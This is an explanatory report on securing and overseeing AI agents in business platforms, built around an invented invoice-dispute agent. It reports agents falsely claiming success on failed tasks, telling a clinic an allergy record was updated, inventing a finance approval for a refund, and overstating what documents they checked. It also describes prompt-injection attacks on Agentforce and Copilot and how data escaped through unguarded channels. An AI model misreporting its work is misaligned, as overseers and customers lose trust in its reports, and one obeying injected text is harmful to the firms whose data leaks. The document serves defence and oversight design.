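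In two August notices in its *Security Advisories*, Salesforce also announced that standard Agentforce actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, would require a person's confirmation to reduce the risk from prompt injection. It only recommended confirmation for actions that customers build themselves, so a firm that has built its own action for issuing credits must turn confirmation on itself.

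### The cases from 2026

Researchers found new ways around both companies' fixes within about a year. In September 2026, Zenity Labs disclosed SalesBleed, an attack on Agentforce that again began with a Web-to-Lead form. This time the data could leave through a channel that Trusted URLs didn't cover, according to *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026). Zenity's test retrieved company names and deal sizes, but an attacker could have requested anything the agent's search tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts. Salesforce received the report in June and finished its fix on 18 August.

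Copilot had a similar problem. After EchoLeak, Microsoft restricted which outside images a browser could load, but other Microsoft services could still contact outside addresses. Cato AI Labs found three flaws that exploited this gap and called them ReLeak. Microsoft has patched all three, and the researchers found no evidence of real attacks, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Microsoft's June advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), records a similar Copilot flaw, which may be one of these three. Microsoft has fixed it and lists it as not exploited.

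In another case, data could leak through email, a tool that the agent was supposed to have. A form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document platform, could trigger actions in a connected Copilot agent and send customer data to an outsider's email address, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). A list of approved web domains does not prevent this kind of leak if the agent can email any address. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) places the flaw in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, and rates its severity at 7.5.

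Researchers found all of these flaws, so the cases show what attackers could have done rather than how often they do it. No attacks are known, which is somewhat reassuring because Microsoft and Salesforce run these services and can search their own logs. But an agent manipulated by an attacker uses its normal access, so an attack is easy to miss.

### Training the model and screening the text

A defence should block attacks without stopping the agent from doing its work. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) measures how many tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes during one, and how often the attack succeeds. A buyer should ask a supplier for all three figures, because an agent could block every attack by refusing every ticket.

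Developers can train a model to resist injected instructions. The best evidence on how well this works comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attacks on agents running on 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and concealed it. About 3 per cent of attacks (8,648) succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. The model's family and training method mattered more than its general ability, so a firm can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

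Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which an outsider filling in a form normally can't, so these rates may overstate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. But an attacker can submit a form many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 39 per cent chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one message will probably resist a similar one, but attackers learn from their failures. Attacks that succeeded against the most resistant models worked on other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time.

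An attack can also disrupt an agent's work without taking control of it. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 40 tasks, injections compromised 19.6 per cent of attacked runs on average. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 8.4 per cent, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0 to 52.6 per cent under attack. In a customer service department, this could mean a backlog of tickets even if no data leaks.

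*INFUSE* used a language model to judge whether tasks were complete, and it probably counted too many as complete. Without an attack, it counted 77.5 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's tasks as complete, while automatic tests counted only 37.5 per cent. By either measure, GPT-4o-mini completed 15 to 19 per cent fewer tasks under attack, so the decline seems real even if the completion rate is uncertain. The models tested are small and cheap, and stronger ones may do better.

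A second defence is screening, where a filter looks for injected instructions and removes them before the agent reads the text. This is difficult because legitimate business messages also contain many instructions. For example, the invoice agent should read "Please credit the ten extra licences". In the ReLeak research, Copilot's built-in protection stopped a blunt instruction but not one that resembled a normal part of the job.

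Some screening methods extract only the data an agent needs instead of searching for suspicious text. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* tested one of these methods on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks, with three ready-made attacks. Such a test can show that a defence stops known attacks, but real attackers can study the defence and adapt. *NetInjectBench* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which adaptive attacks got past several existing defences.

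*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses a harder test. It runs each combination of model and defence 90 times without an attack and 1,433 times with one, and it rewrites some attacks in up to three rounds to make them harder to detect. It also compares two versions of a defence called DRIFT, one that only removes suspected injections and one that also checks the agent's calls against a plan. A firm that is offered a filter should ask for this kind of comparison, because it shows how much of the protection comes from the filter and how much from the other checks.

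### Separating the parts and removing a condition

A designer can separate the part of the system that reads outside text from the part that acts, instead of trying to recognise every attack. The acting part might follow a plan made before anyone opened the ticket, as in the fuller version of DRIFT and in ToolFence's list of permitted calls. Alternatively, a language model without tools might read the ticket and pass only a few values to the acting part.

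In Jing's experiment, separate roles and a sandbox stopped most forbidden actions but also blocked one legitimate task in nine. The attacks weren't hidden in tickets or emails, so the results give only a rough idea of how well these measures would work against attacks that are.

Even when an agent follows a fixed plan, injected text can still change a value it uses, such as the number of licences. The agent then opens the contract and issues a credit as planned, but for the wrong amount. Checks on the order of the steps can't detect this, so the designer must also control where each value comes from.

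The remaining defence is to remove one of the three conditions. If an agent has no access to a record, no wording in a ticket can make it reveal that record, and nobody has to prove that a filter catches every attack. Removing a condition also stops the agent from doing some of its work, possibly much of it if the firm chooses badly, as the ServiceNow researchers' results with ready-made tools suggest.

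Which condition the firm removes also matters, because some restrictions are easier to verify than others. Salesforce and Microsoft both tried to block the routes by which an agent could send data out, but researchers found others. A platform has many ways to contact the outside world, some of which its customers can't see. A firm can more easily verify that an agent can't read a record or issue a credit, because an administrator can try the request and check that the platform refuses it.

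For an agent that handles money or confidential records, the evidence best supports combining separation with narrow access. That evidence comes more from documented failures of filters than from direct comparisons in business software. Training and screening are still worth adding because they reduce the number of attacks that the stricter controls have to stop.

### Redesigning the invoice agent

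The invoice agent meets all three conditions, but the firm can divide its work so that no single part does:

| Part | Outsiders' text | Confidential records | Power to send or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reader, a language model | The ticket | None | None |
| Contract reader, a language model | Only what the customer wrote into a signed contract | That customer's contracts | None |
| Credit program with fixed rules | None, only checked values | That customer's invoice | Small credits and a standard reply |

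The ticket reader fills in a short form with the invoice number and a dispute type chosen from a list. It can't add a summary, because a summary could carry injected text to the next part. An ordinary program then checks that the invoice exists and belongs to the customer who sent the ticket.

The contract reader never receives the ticket. It reads the signed contract and any signed amendments, then returns only the number of licences the customer agreed to buy, which is 30. The credit program subtracts 30 from the 40 licences on the invoice, multiplies the difference by $120 and issues the $1,200 credit. It sends a standard reply, without links or pictures, to the address in the CRM.

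Some risk remains because the customer may have written part of the contract. Suppose a misleading passage in an amendment makes the contract reader return 20 instead of 30. The credit would then be $2,400, which exceeds the agent's limit, so a person would have to decide. The worst result without a person's involvement is a loss of up to $1,200, through an unjustified credit on the customer's own invoice. Few customers would attempt this fraud, because the credit would be in their name.

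The new design also deals with false claims of authority. *NetInjectBench* tests whether agents that manage computer networks will act when the only authorization appears in outside text, such as a ticket. The invoice agent could face the same problem if a customer wrote that a sales manager had agreed to a larger credit. The ticket reader's form has no field for such a claim, so it can't affect the amount. A customer who really was promised a larger credit has to wait for a clerk to confirm it.

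This is one drawback of the design. A customer may also dispute three invoices in one email, or describe a problem that isn't on the list. If 45 of the day's 300 disputes didn't fit the form, clerks would handle those 45, or 15 per cent of the total. The firm can find the actual share by running a few hundred old tickets through both designs and comparing how many each one settles correctly.

It should then repeat the test on a test version of the platforms, with harmless instructions planted in copies of those tickets. If none of 100 planted instructions works, similar attacks could still succeed up to about 3 per cent of the time, because the upper limit after zero successes in n trials is roughly 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. An attacker who adapts may succeed more often. The owner should run the test again whenever the supplier changes the model.

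The redesign protects only this agent. The ticket stays on the platform, where another agent might read it while preparing a weekly report for the head of sales. If that agent can also search the CRM and send emails, it meets all three conditions again. The firm's inventory should therefore record which agents read outsiders' text, including text that another program has copied into an internal record.

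A deployer usually can't split up an agent that comes built into a platform, but it can often choose which records the agent searches and which actions it may take. It can also limit what outsiders can submit. After ForcedLeak, The Hacker News passed on advice to validate form entries and to search existing leads for unusual instructions. A phone number field, for example, can reject a paragraph of text, but a field for describing a billing problem has to accept one, so the agent that reads it should have as little access as possible.

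## Deciding which actions a person must approve

An agent can make mistakes even when its permissions are narrow and nobody is trying to mislead it. The invoice agent might miss an amendment, credit the wrong invoice, or tell the customer about a credit that the finance system refused. The firm can require a person's approval before an action takes effect, but employees can check only a limited number of actions a day. To use their time well, the firm needs to know how often agents fail and which failures would do real damage.

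### Scores in simulated offices

Most evidence on how often agents fail comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. They usually run in simulated software, where a mistake harms nobody.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), from the automation company Zapier, covers sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and HR. In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The CRM holds three deals with nearly the same name, the spreadsheets contain outdated exchange rates, and the rule about whom to notify is in an email that the agent must find. The agent passes only if it updates the right deal, sends two teams the correct amount and does not notify three other teams.

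ServiceNow's *EnterpriseOps-Gym* has 1,150 tasks in eight fields, including HR and IT. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version (*EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA*, 2026). It also publishes results for the tau-bench family, in which an agent serves a simulated customer who replies to it. Salesforce researchers also use simulated customers in the 555 tasks of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026). An agent fails one of these tasks if it does something prohibited along the way, even if the final records are correct.

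| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Below 10% (April 2026) | 43% in HR to 68% in marketing and operations (December 2026) |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 37.4% (at launch) | 51.1% (December 2026, Artificial Analysis' version) |
| CRM-Agent-Bench | None (new in October 2026) | 83.6% |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (technical support) | Not comparable | 99.1% |
| τ³-Banking (bank customer support) | Not comparable | 51.3% |

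Scores can become outdated within months. AutomationBench's best score rose from below 10 per cent to as much as 68 per cent in eight months, although Zapier may have changed the test between versions. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom* page lists several models close to 99 per cent, so that test no longer separates good agents from very good ones. Its *τ³-Banking* page covers a newer test, on which the best model completes only about half the tasks. But the best score on Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* page was 51.1 per cent in December, almost the same as in July, although newer models had taken the test. The remaining tasks may be very hard, or some of the checks may be faulty.

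Several older benchmarks measured slightly different things. TheAgentCompany simulates a small software company with colleagues played by language models and gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, as *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes. CRMArena-Pro mostly grades answers rather than changes to records, according to Banerjee and colleagues. Bechard and colleagues took their ServiceNow tasks from the WorkArena benchmark but replaced its scoring with checks on the live platform. A supplier that quotes a score from any of these benchmarks should also give the date and the scoring rule.

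### From a benchmark score to an error rate

On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the leading model in July passed 79 per cent of the individual checks but only 51 per cent of whole tasks, because one missed check fails the task. Benchmark designers also choose difficult tasks and add traps, and an agent that gives up before issuing a credit fails the task without costing the firm any money. A score of 51 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the invoice agent would get half its credits wrong.

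Harmful actions are a better guide to the need for approval than incomplete tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) counts violations of "guardrails", conditions that are true at the start of a task and that the agent must keep true, such as a particular team receiving no email. Every model broke some guardrails, averaging between 0.46 and 1.26 violations per task. In CRM-Agent-Bench, agents broke an explicit prohibition in about 9 per cent of attempts at the 165 tasks that contain one. Agents also tend to continue when they should stop. In the original EnterpriseOps-Gym results, the best model refused only 53.9 per cent of impossible tasks.

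An agent's success depends as much on the department as on the model. In CRM-Agent-Bench, the 16 systems tested averaged 56 per cent on customer support and 90 per cent on onboarding. The best system for customer support, with 68 per cent, ranked twelfth overall. The ranking of departments also changes over time. In July, Artificial Analysis found that finance was the hardest field in AutomationBench. Agents met about a third of its objectives on average, compared with about 60 per cent in support and operations. By December, the best score Zapier reported was 65 per cent in finance and 46 per cent in support. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis averaged the share of objectives met across all models, while Zapier reported the share of whole tasks completed by the best model. Still, a firm that kept agents out of finance in July because of such a test would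 have good reason to repeat the test in December.

Zapier, ServiceNow and Salesforce each built one of these benchmarks, and all three sell products for agents. A vendor can benefit from a test that its own agents pass, or from a hard test that makes its tools look necessary. The firm can test agents better on its own old tickets, especially if it also scores its clerks on them. Without the clerks' score, it can't tell whether an agent that settles 90 per cent of disputes correctly is a risk or an improvement.

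### When the agent reports success

Agents often don't tell anyone when they can't finish a task, as a clerk usually would. In one analysis by Zapier, agents using Anthropic's Opus reported success in 72 per cent of the tasks they failed, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 91 per cent for Google's Gemini.

In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues tested this behaviour in 19 models with 41 business requests. In most tasks, a gateway refused every change and returned a message that nothing had changed. In one such task, the user asked the agent to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic about it. In 10 of 57 runs, the agent told the clinic that the record was up to date. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40 per cent) contained a violation. False claims were the most common kind, occurring in 290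 runs. Even the four best models had violations in 22 to 24 per cent of their runs.

Every task contained a trap, so these rates are far higher than a firm should expect in ordinary work. Eon also sells the simulated companies on which the test runs. The comparison between models is still useful. On refunds and order support, GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 had 12. On tasks with confidential information or planted documents, Claude Opus 5.5 had violations in 3 of 36 runs, compared with 12 for GPT-6 Astra. An agent can also have a low violation rate because it does very little. Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the four lowest violation rates but completed only 30 of its 122 answered runs correctly.

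When an agent falsely says it has recorded a patient's allergy, the clinic believes the allergy is on file, and there is no wrong record for an auditor to find. An agent's message can also be correct while the record is wrong. In one CRM-Agent-Bench run, an agent charged a customer $15.50 twice and gave a reply that passed every check on its wording. The mistake showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155. Banerjee and colleagues found that grading only the reply would have overstated success by about 11 percentage points for four of the systems.

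Some products leave it to the agent to ask for help when it's unsure, but this doesn't cover cases where the agent wrongly concludes that it has finished. The firm should decide in advance which actions need approval and have the platform enforce the decision. The platform must also take the approval from the approver's own account rather than rely on the agent's report of it. In one of Eon's runs, a model told a customer that the finance department had approved a full refund, although the model had never contacted the department.

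### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A demonstration shows that an agent can do a task, but a firm needs the agent to do it correctly every day. Researchers therefore run the same task k times and count it as passed only if all k runs succeed, a measure called pass^k.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, the leader on CRM-Agent-Bench, averaged 85.5 per cent over three rounds but completed only 78.2 per cent of the tasks in all three. If its failures had been independent, that second figure would have been about 62.6 per cent (0.855³). It is higher because the failures are concentrated in certain tasks. A firm can therefore find out which kinds of ticket the agent gets wrong and send those to clerks. A single test isn't enough to find them, though. The model passed 480 tasks in each of the second and third rounds, but 30 tasks had a different result in one than in the other.

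The model that scores highest on one attempt isn't always the most consistent. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, which tests agents on questions about spreadsheets and documents, Inkling 2 Small scores highest on one attempt, at 71.3 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest when agents must succeed five times out of five, at 62.5 per cent.

Small errors also accumulate within a single task. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to settle a dispute and gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. On a day with 300 such tickets, about 55 would contain at least one mistake. To get 99 per cent of tickets entirely right, the agent would need about 99.95 per cent accuracy at every step.

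The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. Real agents do correct some errors, as the agent that ordered the iPad did after trying several wrong addresses. But an agent that opens the wrong customer's contract at step 3 will probably get the later steps wrong too. The calculation is most useful as an argument for giving the agent fewer steps to choose. The redesigned invoice agent works this way, since its language models only have to read two documents correctly.

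### Sorting the steps of the disputed invoice

Approval is most valuable where a mistake would be expensive and hard to undo. A firm can sort its agents' actions by four properties:

- Reversibility: whether the firm can undo the action, how quickly it must do so and what that costs.
- Amount: how much money or how many records one mistake can affect.
- Effect outside the firm: whether a customer, supplier or authority will see the result or rely on it.
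- Legal weight: whether the action makes a promise, changes what someone owes or creates a legal duty.

Applied to the $4,800 invoice, the sorting might look like this:

| Step | Reversibility | Amount | Effect outside the firm | Legal weight | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | Nothing to undo | None | None | Low | Automatic |
| Read the contract | The agent can't unread it | None | None, unless the contents leave the firm | Confidentiality | Automatic, within narrow permissions |
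| Draft the credit | Easy: delete the draft | None | None | None | Automatic |
| Issue the $1,200 credit | Possible, but awkward once the customer knows | $1,200 | The customer owes less | Changes a debt and the accounts | Automatic below a limit, with later checks |
| Send the reply | Impossible | Whatever the reply promises | The customer relies on it | May count as a promise or admission | Standard text automatic, free text approved |
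| Close the ticket | Easy: reopen it | None | Small | Low | Automatic |

The reply needs more care than the credit because the firm can reverse a credit in the finance system but can't take back an email promising one once the customer has read it. A firm that requires approval only for financial transactions would let the email go out without approval, since it has no amount attached.

One serious answer out of the four is enough to justify requiring approval, so the firm shouldn't average them. An email that reveals another customer's prices involves no money and changes no record, but it may be the most damaging thing the agent could do. The amount should also include the number of records affected, because closing one ticket is trivial but a single request could close 500.

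The same action can belong in different groups at different times. The firm can normally recover a mistaken credit by adding it to the next invoice, but not if the customer has cancelled and won't get another invoice. The approval rule can account for this if the platform stores the customer's status. The rule shouldn't depend on the agent's description of the case, because the agent might be wrong about the fact that makes approval necessary.

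### How many hours approval takes

If a larger firm's agents take 40,000 actions a day and it sends only 2 per cent of them to a person, its employees would have 800 actions to review each day. At 90 seconds each, the approvals would take 20 hours a day, which is full-time work for about three employees.

If the agents' activity grows by 15 per cent a month, the rate Salesforce reported for its own agents, the approval work doubles in five months (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01) and takes about 107 hours a day after a year. To keep it at 20 hours a day after five months, the firm would have to send 1 per cent of actions for approval instead of 2, or its staff would have to approve each one in half the time, 45 seconds. Reviews can get shorter without anyone deciding that they should, because people facing a longer queue can start to check less carefully.

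Ninety seconds is enough time for a clerk to compare the 30 licences in a contract with the 40 on an invoice if the approval screen shows both passages, but not to search a long contract for amendments. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, the clerk can check the arithmetic but not whether the agent read the right document.

The work is also dull because mistakes are rare. If 2 per cent of the requests are wrong, an employee sees about one mistake every 75 minutes. After an hour of correct credits, it's tempting to approve the next one without opening the contract.

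### What people do with approval requests

The best-known evidence on how people approve agents' actions comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of its coding agent, Claude Code, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*.

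Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. According to the personal website jc-aiwiki, interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes the same pattern without the figures. Experienced users seem to stop checking each step and watch for signs that something is going wrong.

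The study can't show that this makes them safer. Users who reach 750 sessions are probably more enthusiastic about agents than those who stop after ten, which may explain part of the difference. Anthropic also cautions that some users may simply be changing a default setting they never liked. The method also depends on someone watching. A programmer can see a coding agent go wrong and press a key to stop it, but nobody is watching when a customer's ticket starts the invoice agent at night.

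Resilient Cyber also reports that users approve 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests and treats this as a sign of fatigue. The rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, because a careful user would approve 95 per cent of requests if 95 per cent were harmless. Testing whether people notice bad requests requires knowing which requests were bad. The researchers knew this in the experiment where people wrote their own permission rules, and they found that participants had approved most of the overreaching actions that went through.

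*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how the work needing approval can grow faster than the number of people approving it, using data from a company that sells customer support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

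| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Almost all the extra reviews during the study were approvals without comment, which roughly doubled, while the median reviewer continued to write about three reviews with comments a month. The total number of changes tripled and the share without human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent, so the number of changes that no person reviewed must have grown roughly ninefold.

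A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read the code closely and found nothing to criticise. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. Many of the earlier reviews may have added little, or automated review may have caught enough of the mistakes. But He and colleagues point out that the reversal rate doesn't capture many defects and long-term problems. The study also covers only one company, and an unusually enthusiastic one.

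Automatic approval can be a more deliberate way to reduce the number of requests. Cursor's coding agent can take actions without asking if they are on an approved list or confined to a sandbox. For actions that need judgment, Cursor uses a classifier, a model that sorts them into safe and unsafe. The classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks and explains why, so the agent can often try something safer without asking anyone. The agent interrupts the user in only about 7 per cent of chats in this mode. However, this figure comes from the vendor and measures convenience, not how many harmful actions the classifier missed.

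A firm can test how well its approvers catch mistakes by planting some. It could create a few test customers in the finance system, add 20 wrong credits for them to a month's approval requests, and count how many the clerks reject. If they reject 12, approval stops about 60 per cent of such mistakes. The firm should tell its clerks that it does this, partly to be fair and partly because people look harder when they expect to find something.

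### Five ways to use limited attention

Suppose each of the invented firm's 300 agent-closed tickets leads to a credit, and 12 of the credits exceed $1,200. The firm could check its agents' work in several ways:

| Method | Daily work at 90 seconds per check | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 2,000 record changes | 50 hours | No change takes effect without a person | Attention fades, and most checks are trivial |
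| Approve credits above $1,200 | 18 minutes | Time for a careful check of large credits | Misses repeated small mistakes |
| Limit total credits per day | None until the agent reaches the limit | Caps the loss, whatever the cause | Doesn't find mistakes below the limit |
| Hold credits until the next morning | Depends on how many someone checks | Mistakes can surface before they take effect | If nobody looks, every credit goes through |
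| Check 5 per cent afterwards | 23 minutes | Measures the error rate | The sampled mistakes have already happened |

Approving every action is reasonable for a new agent's first few days or for a very small number of dangerous actions. Approving every action permanently would take more than six employees' working time at this firm, and the evidence from code review suggests they would soon approve most changes without comment.

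A threshold gives the clerk more time for large credits. With only 12 to check each day, a clerk could spend five minutes on each instead of 90 seconds and still finish within an hour. However, the firm can't choose a sensible threshold until it has measured how often the agent is wrong. Suppose a 90-second check costs $1 in wages, 2 per cent of credits are entirely wrong, and the checker catches half of those. Checking then saves an average of 1 per cent of the credit, so it pays for itself on any credit above $100, and a threshold of $1,200 is much too high. If only 0.1 per cent of credits are wrong, checking a $1,200 credit saves an average of 60 cents, which is less than the check costs.

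Spending limits work even when nobody understands what has gone wrong. With a limit of $10,000 a day, a faulty agent that would otherwise issue 300 wrong credits of $1,200 can issue only eight before the next one has to wait for a person. But an agent that wrongly credits $50 each to 100 customers a day stays below the limit indefinitely, and on a busy day correct credits alone can use up the limit.

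Delayed execution gives the firm a period in which an action is still easy to cancel. In the earlier example, a clerk found the contract's amendment a minute after the agent prepared the credit, so even a short delay would have left time to cancel it. A delay also lets a program compare the day's credits, which could reveal that an agent had credited the same customer twice. The reply to the customer must wait as well, or the customer may learn of a credit that the firm later cancels. Delay is a poor choice for actions such as password resets, where the customer needs the result immediately.

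Calling this method a "hold" can make it sound safer than it is, because a credit goes through unless someone objects, even if nobody has looked at it. A firm that uses delays should therefore record whether anyone looked at the list of waiting credits.

### What a sample can find

Checking a sample of actions afterwards takes little time, but the chance of finding a problem depends heavily on how common it is. If a program selects 5 per cent of credits at random, each wrong credit has a 95 per cent chance of being missed. With 10 wrong credits, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With 50, it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent.

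These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every mistake in the sample. A reviewer who notices only half of them has about a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one of 10 wrong credits and a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one of 50. A sample is small enough to check carefully. The reviewer should read the contract before looking at the agent's result, since someone who has already seen "30 licences" is more likely to find 30 in the text.

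Sampling is therefore useful for finding a persistent fault, but it is unlikely to stop a single expensive mistake. If the invoice agent makes 10 wrong credits a day, a 5 per cent sample has a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one within five working days. By then the agent will have issued 50 wrong credits, worth up to $60,000. If the agent makes one wrong credit of $12,000, the same sample will miss it 19 times out of 20. Large credits therefore need approval beforehand, while a daily limit and a sample are enough for small ones.

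The firm can vary the share of credits it checks. For example, it could check 20 per cent of credits above $600 and 3 per cent of the rest, plus a few extra cases from ticket types on which the agent has failed before. It should keep some purely random checks, because targeted checks can miss kinds of mistakes that nobody expects.

The firm can then use the results to decide how much approval the agent needs. At 15 credits a day, it checks 300 in 20 working days. If all 300 are correct, the true error rate is probably below 1 per cent, by the same 3/n rule that applied to the planted instructions. That isn't low enough to issue $1,200 credits without approval, which by the calculation above requires an error rate of at most about 0.17 per cent. The firm would need about 1,800 careful checks that find no errors, which would take six days if it checked every credit. Until then, it could set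 the threshold at $200 and send the disputed invoice's $1,200 credit to a clerk.

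## Keeping records that show who did what across systems

An auditor who asks about the credit six months later can't rely on the clerk's memory, and the clerk may have left. The firm needs an audit log, a protected record of who did what, to which record, when and with what authority. The log is good enough if a stranger can use it to answer six questions:

| Question | What the log needs | Entry for the disputed invoice |
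|---|---|---|
| What changed? | The record, its old and new values, and the time | Invoice 8841, from $4,800 to $3,600 at 10:31 |
| Which agent changed it? | The agent's identity, model version and run number | Invoice agent, run 4417 |
| For whom? | The principal and whatever started the run | The billing clerk, from ticket 5512 |
| Under which permission? | The token's number and the limits in force that day | Credits of up to $1,200 |
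| On what information? | Each record the agent read, with its version | Ticket 5512 and contract 207, version 3 |
| With whose approval? | The approver and what the approver saw, or the rule that made approval unnecessary | None needed up to $1,200 |

Platforms often log changes but not reads, so nobody can tell what information the agent had. The log should record which version of a document the agent read, since someone may edit a contract, for example, after the agent has read it. It should also include requests that a platform refused and any change to the agent's own instructions or permissions. Ibrahim and Li argue that a firm can't prevent all misuse by agents whose connections keep changing, so it needs a faithful record of delegations and permission checks for later audit.

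### One identifier for the whole run

No single platform can answer all six questions, because the ticket, the contract and the credit are in different systems. A shared trace identifier connects their logs:

1. The program that starts the agent generates a long random identifier for the run.
2. That program attaches the identifier to every request the agent sends, including requests for tokens and requests to other agents.
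3. Each platform writes the identifier into its own log entry, along with a number for the step and the number of the step that caused it.
4. An investigator searches every log for the identifier and puts the entries in order.

A web standard called W3C Trace Context defines a format for these identifiers. An ordinary program should attach them, because a language model might leave one out or copy it wrongly.

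Step 3 is the weak point because the firm rents its platforms and can't make them store an identifier they don't support. But the firm can write the identifier into a field of the record, such as the credit's reference field. It can also send requests through a gateway that logs the identifier next to the platform's request number.

Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to join the logs on whatever values they have in common. Graeber demonstrates this in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* with a staged case in which an agent emailed "Here is your invoice" to an outside finance chief. Microsoft's email log named the user and gave the agent's number, but the network address in it belonged to Microsoft. Two values in the email log, a request number and a token number, also appeared in the log of API requests, which had the sender's real address. The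 token number appeared again in the sign-in log, which gave the agent's name and permissions.

Even then, Graeber had to infer from two technical fields that the agent was acting on the user's behalf, because Microsoft doesn't label this directly. The order of events was also easy to get wrong. The agent received its token 20 seconds before the email went out, but the sign-in entry has a second timestamp almost two minutes after the email. None of the three entries contains the instruction that led to the email, so they can't show whether the user asked for it.

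### The credit in three ordinary logs

Suppose an auditor finds a signed amendment for the other ten licences, so the credit was a mistake. If the agent worked through the clerk's login, the auditor has these entries:

| Time | Platform | User | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | Ticketing | Billing clerk | Opened ticket 5512 |
| 10:30 | CRM | Billing clerk | Viewed contract 207 |
| 10:31 | Finance | Billing clerk | Issued a $1,200 credit on invoice 8841 |
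| 10:31 | Ticketing | Billing clerk | Sent a reply and closed ticket 5512 |

The amount and the time are clear, but who did the work is uncertain. The clerk may have done everything by hand and overlooked the amendment. The agent may have settled the dispute while the clerk was at lunch, or the clerk may have checked the agent's draft and submitted it. The speed suggests an agent, but an experienced clerk could also settle a simple dispute in a minute.

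The logs don't show that the clerk's login opened contract 207 because of this ticket, since the clerk might have had another dispute open with the same customer. The auditor also can't tell whether anyone searched for amendments. Depending on what happened, the firm might have to train the clerk, repair the agent or change the approval rule, but it would be guessing which.

### The same credit in linked logs

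Now suppose the agent had its own account and a token naming both parties, and every system stored the run's identifier. A search for run 4417 returns the following:

| Time | System | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30:02 | Authorization server | Issued a token to the invoice agent, for the billing clerk, to read this customer's licence contracts and issue credits of up to $1,200 |
| 10:30:05 | Ticketing | Invoice agent read ticket 5512 |
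| 10:30:11 | CRM | Invoice agent searched for licence contracts and amendments and received one result, contract 207, version 3 |
| 10:31:20 | Finance | Approval rule 6 applied: no approval needed up to $1,200 |
| 10:31:21 | Finance | Invoice agent, for the billing clerk, reduced invoice 8841 from $4,800 to $3,600 |
| 10:31:40 | Ticketing | Invoice agent sent a reply and closed ticket 5512 |

The agent did search the CRM for amendments, but the search didn't return this one. The auditor finds it filed under the customer's parent company, whose records the token didn't cover. The cause was a missing permission, so retraining the clerk or buying a better model wouldn't have helped. The log has to record the permissions as they were that morning, because the agent's owner may have widened them since.

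These entries don't show whether the clerk was watching, because nothing in the finance system triggered an approval request. They also don't show whether the agent would have understood the amendment if it had received it.

### The agent's own explanation

The agent may also have described its work, such as by writing "I checked your contract and all amendments." This statement belongs in the file because the customer may have relied on it, but it isn't evidence that the agent checked those documents. The CRM's entry shows that the agent saw only one document.

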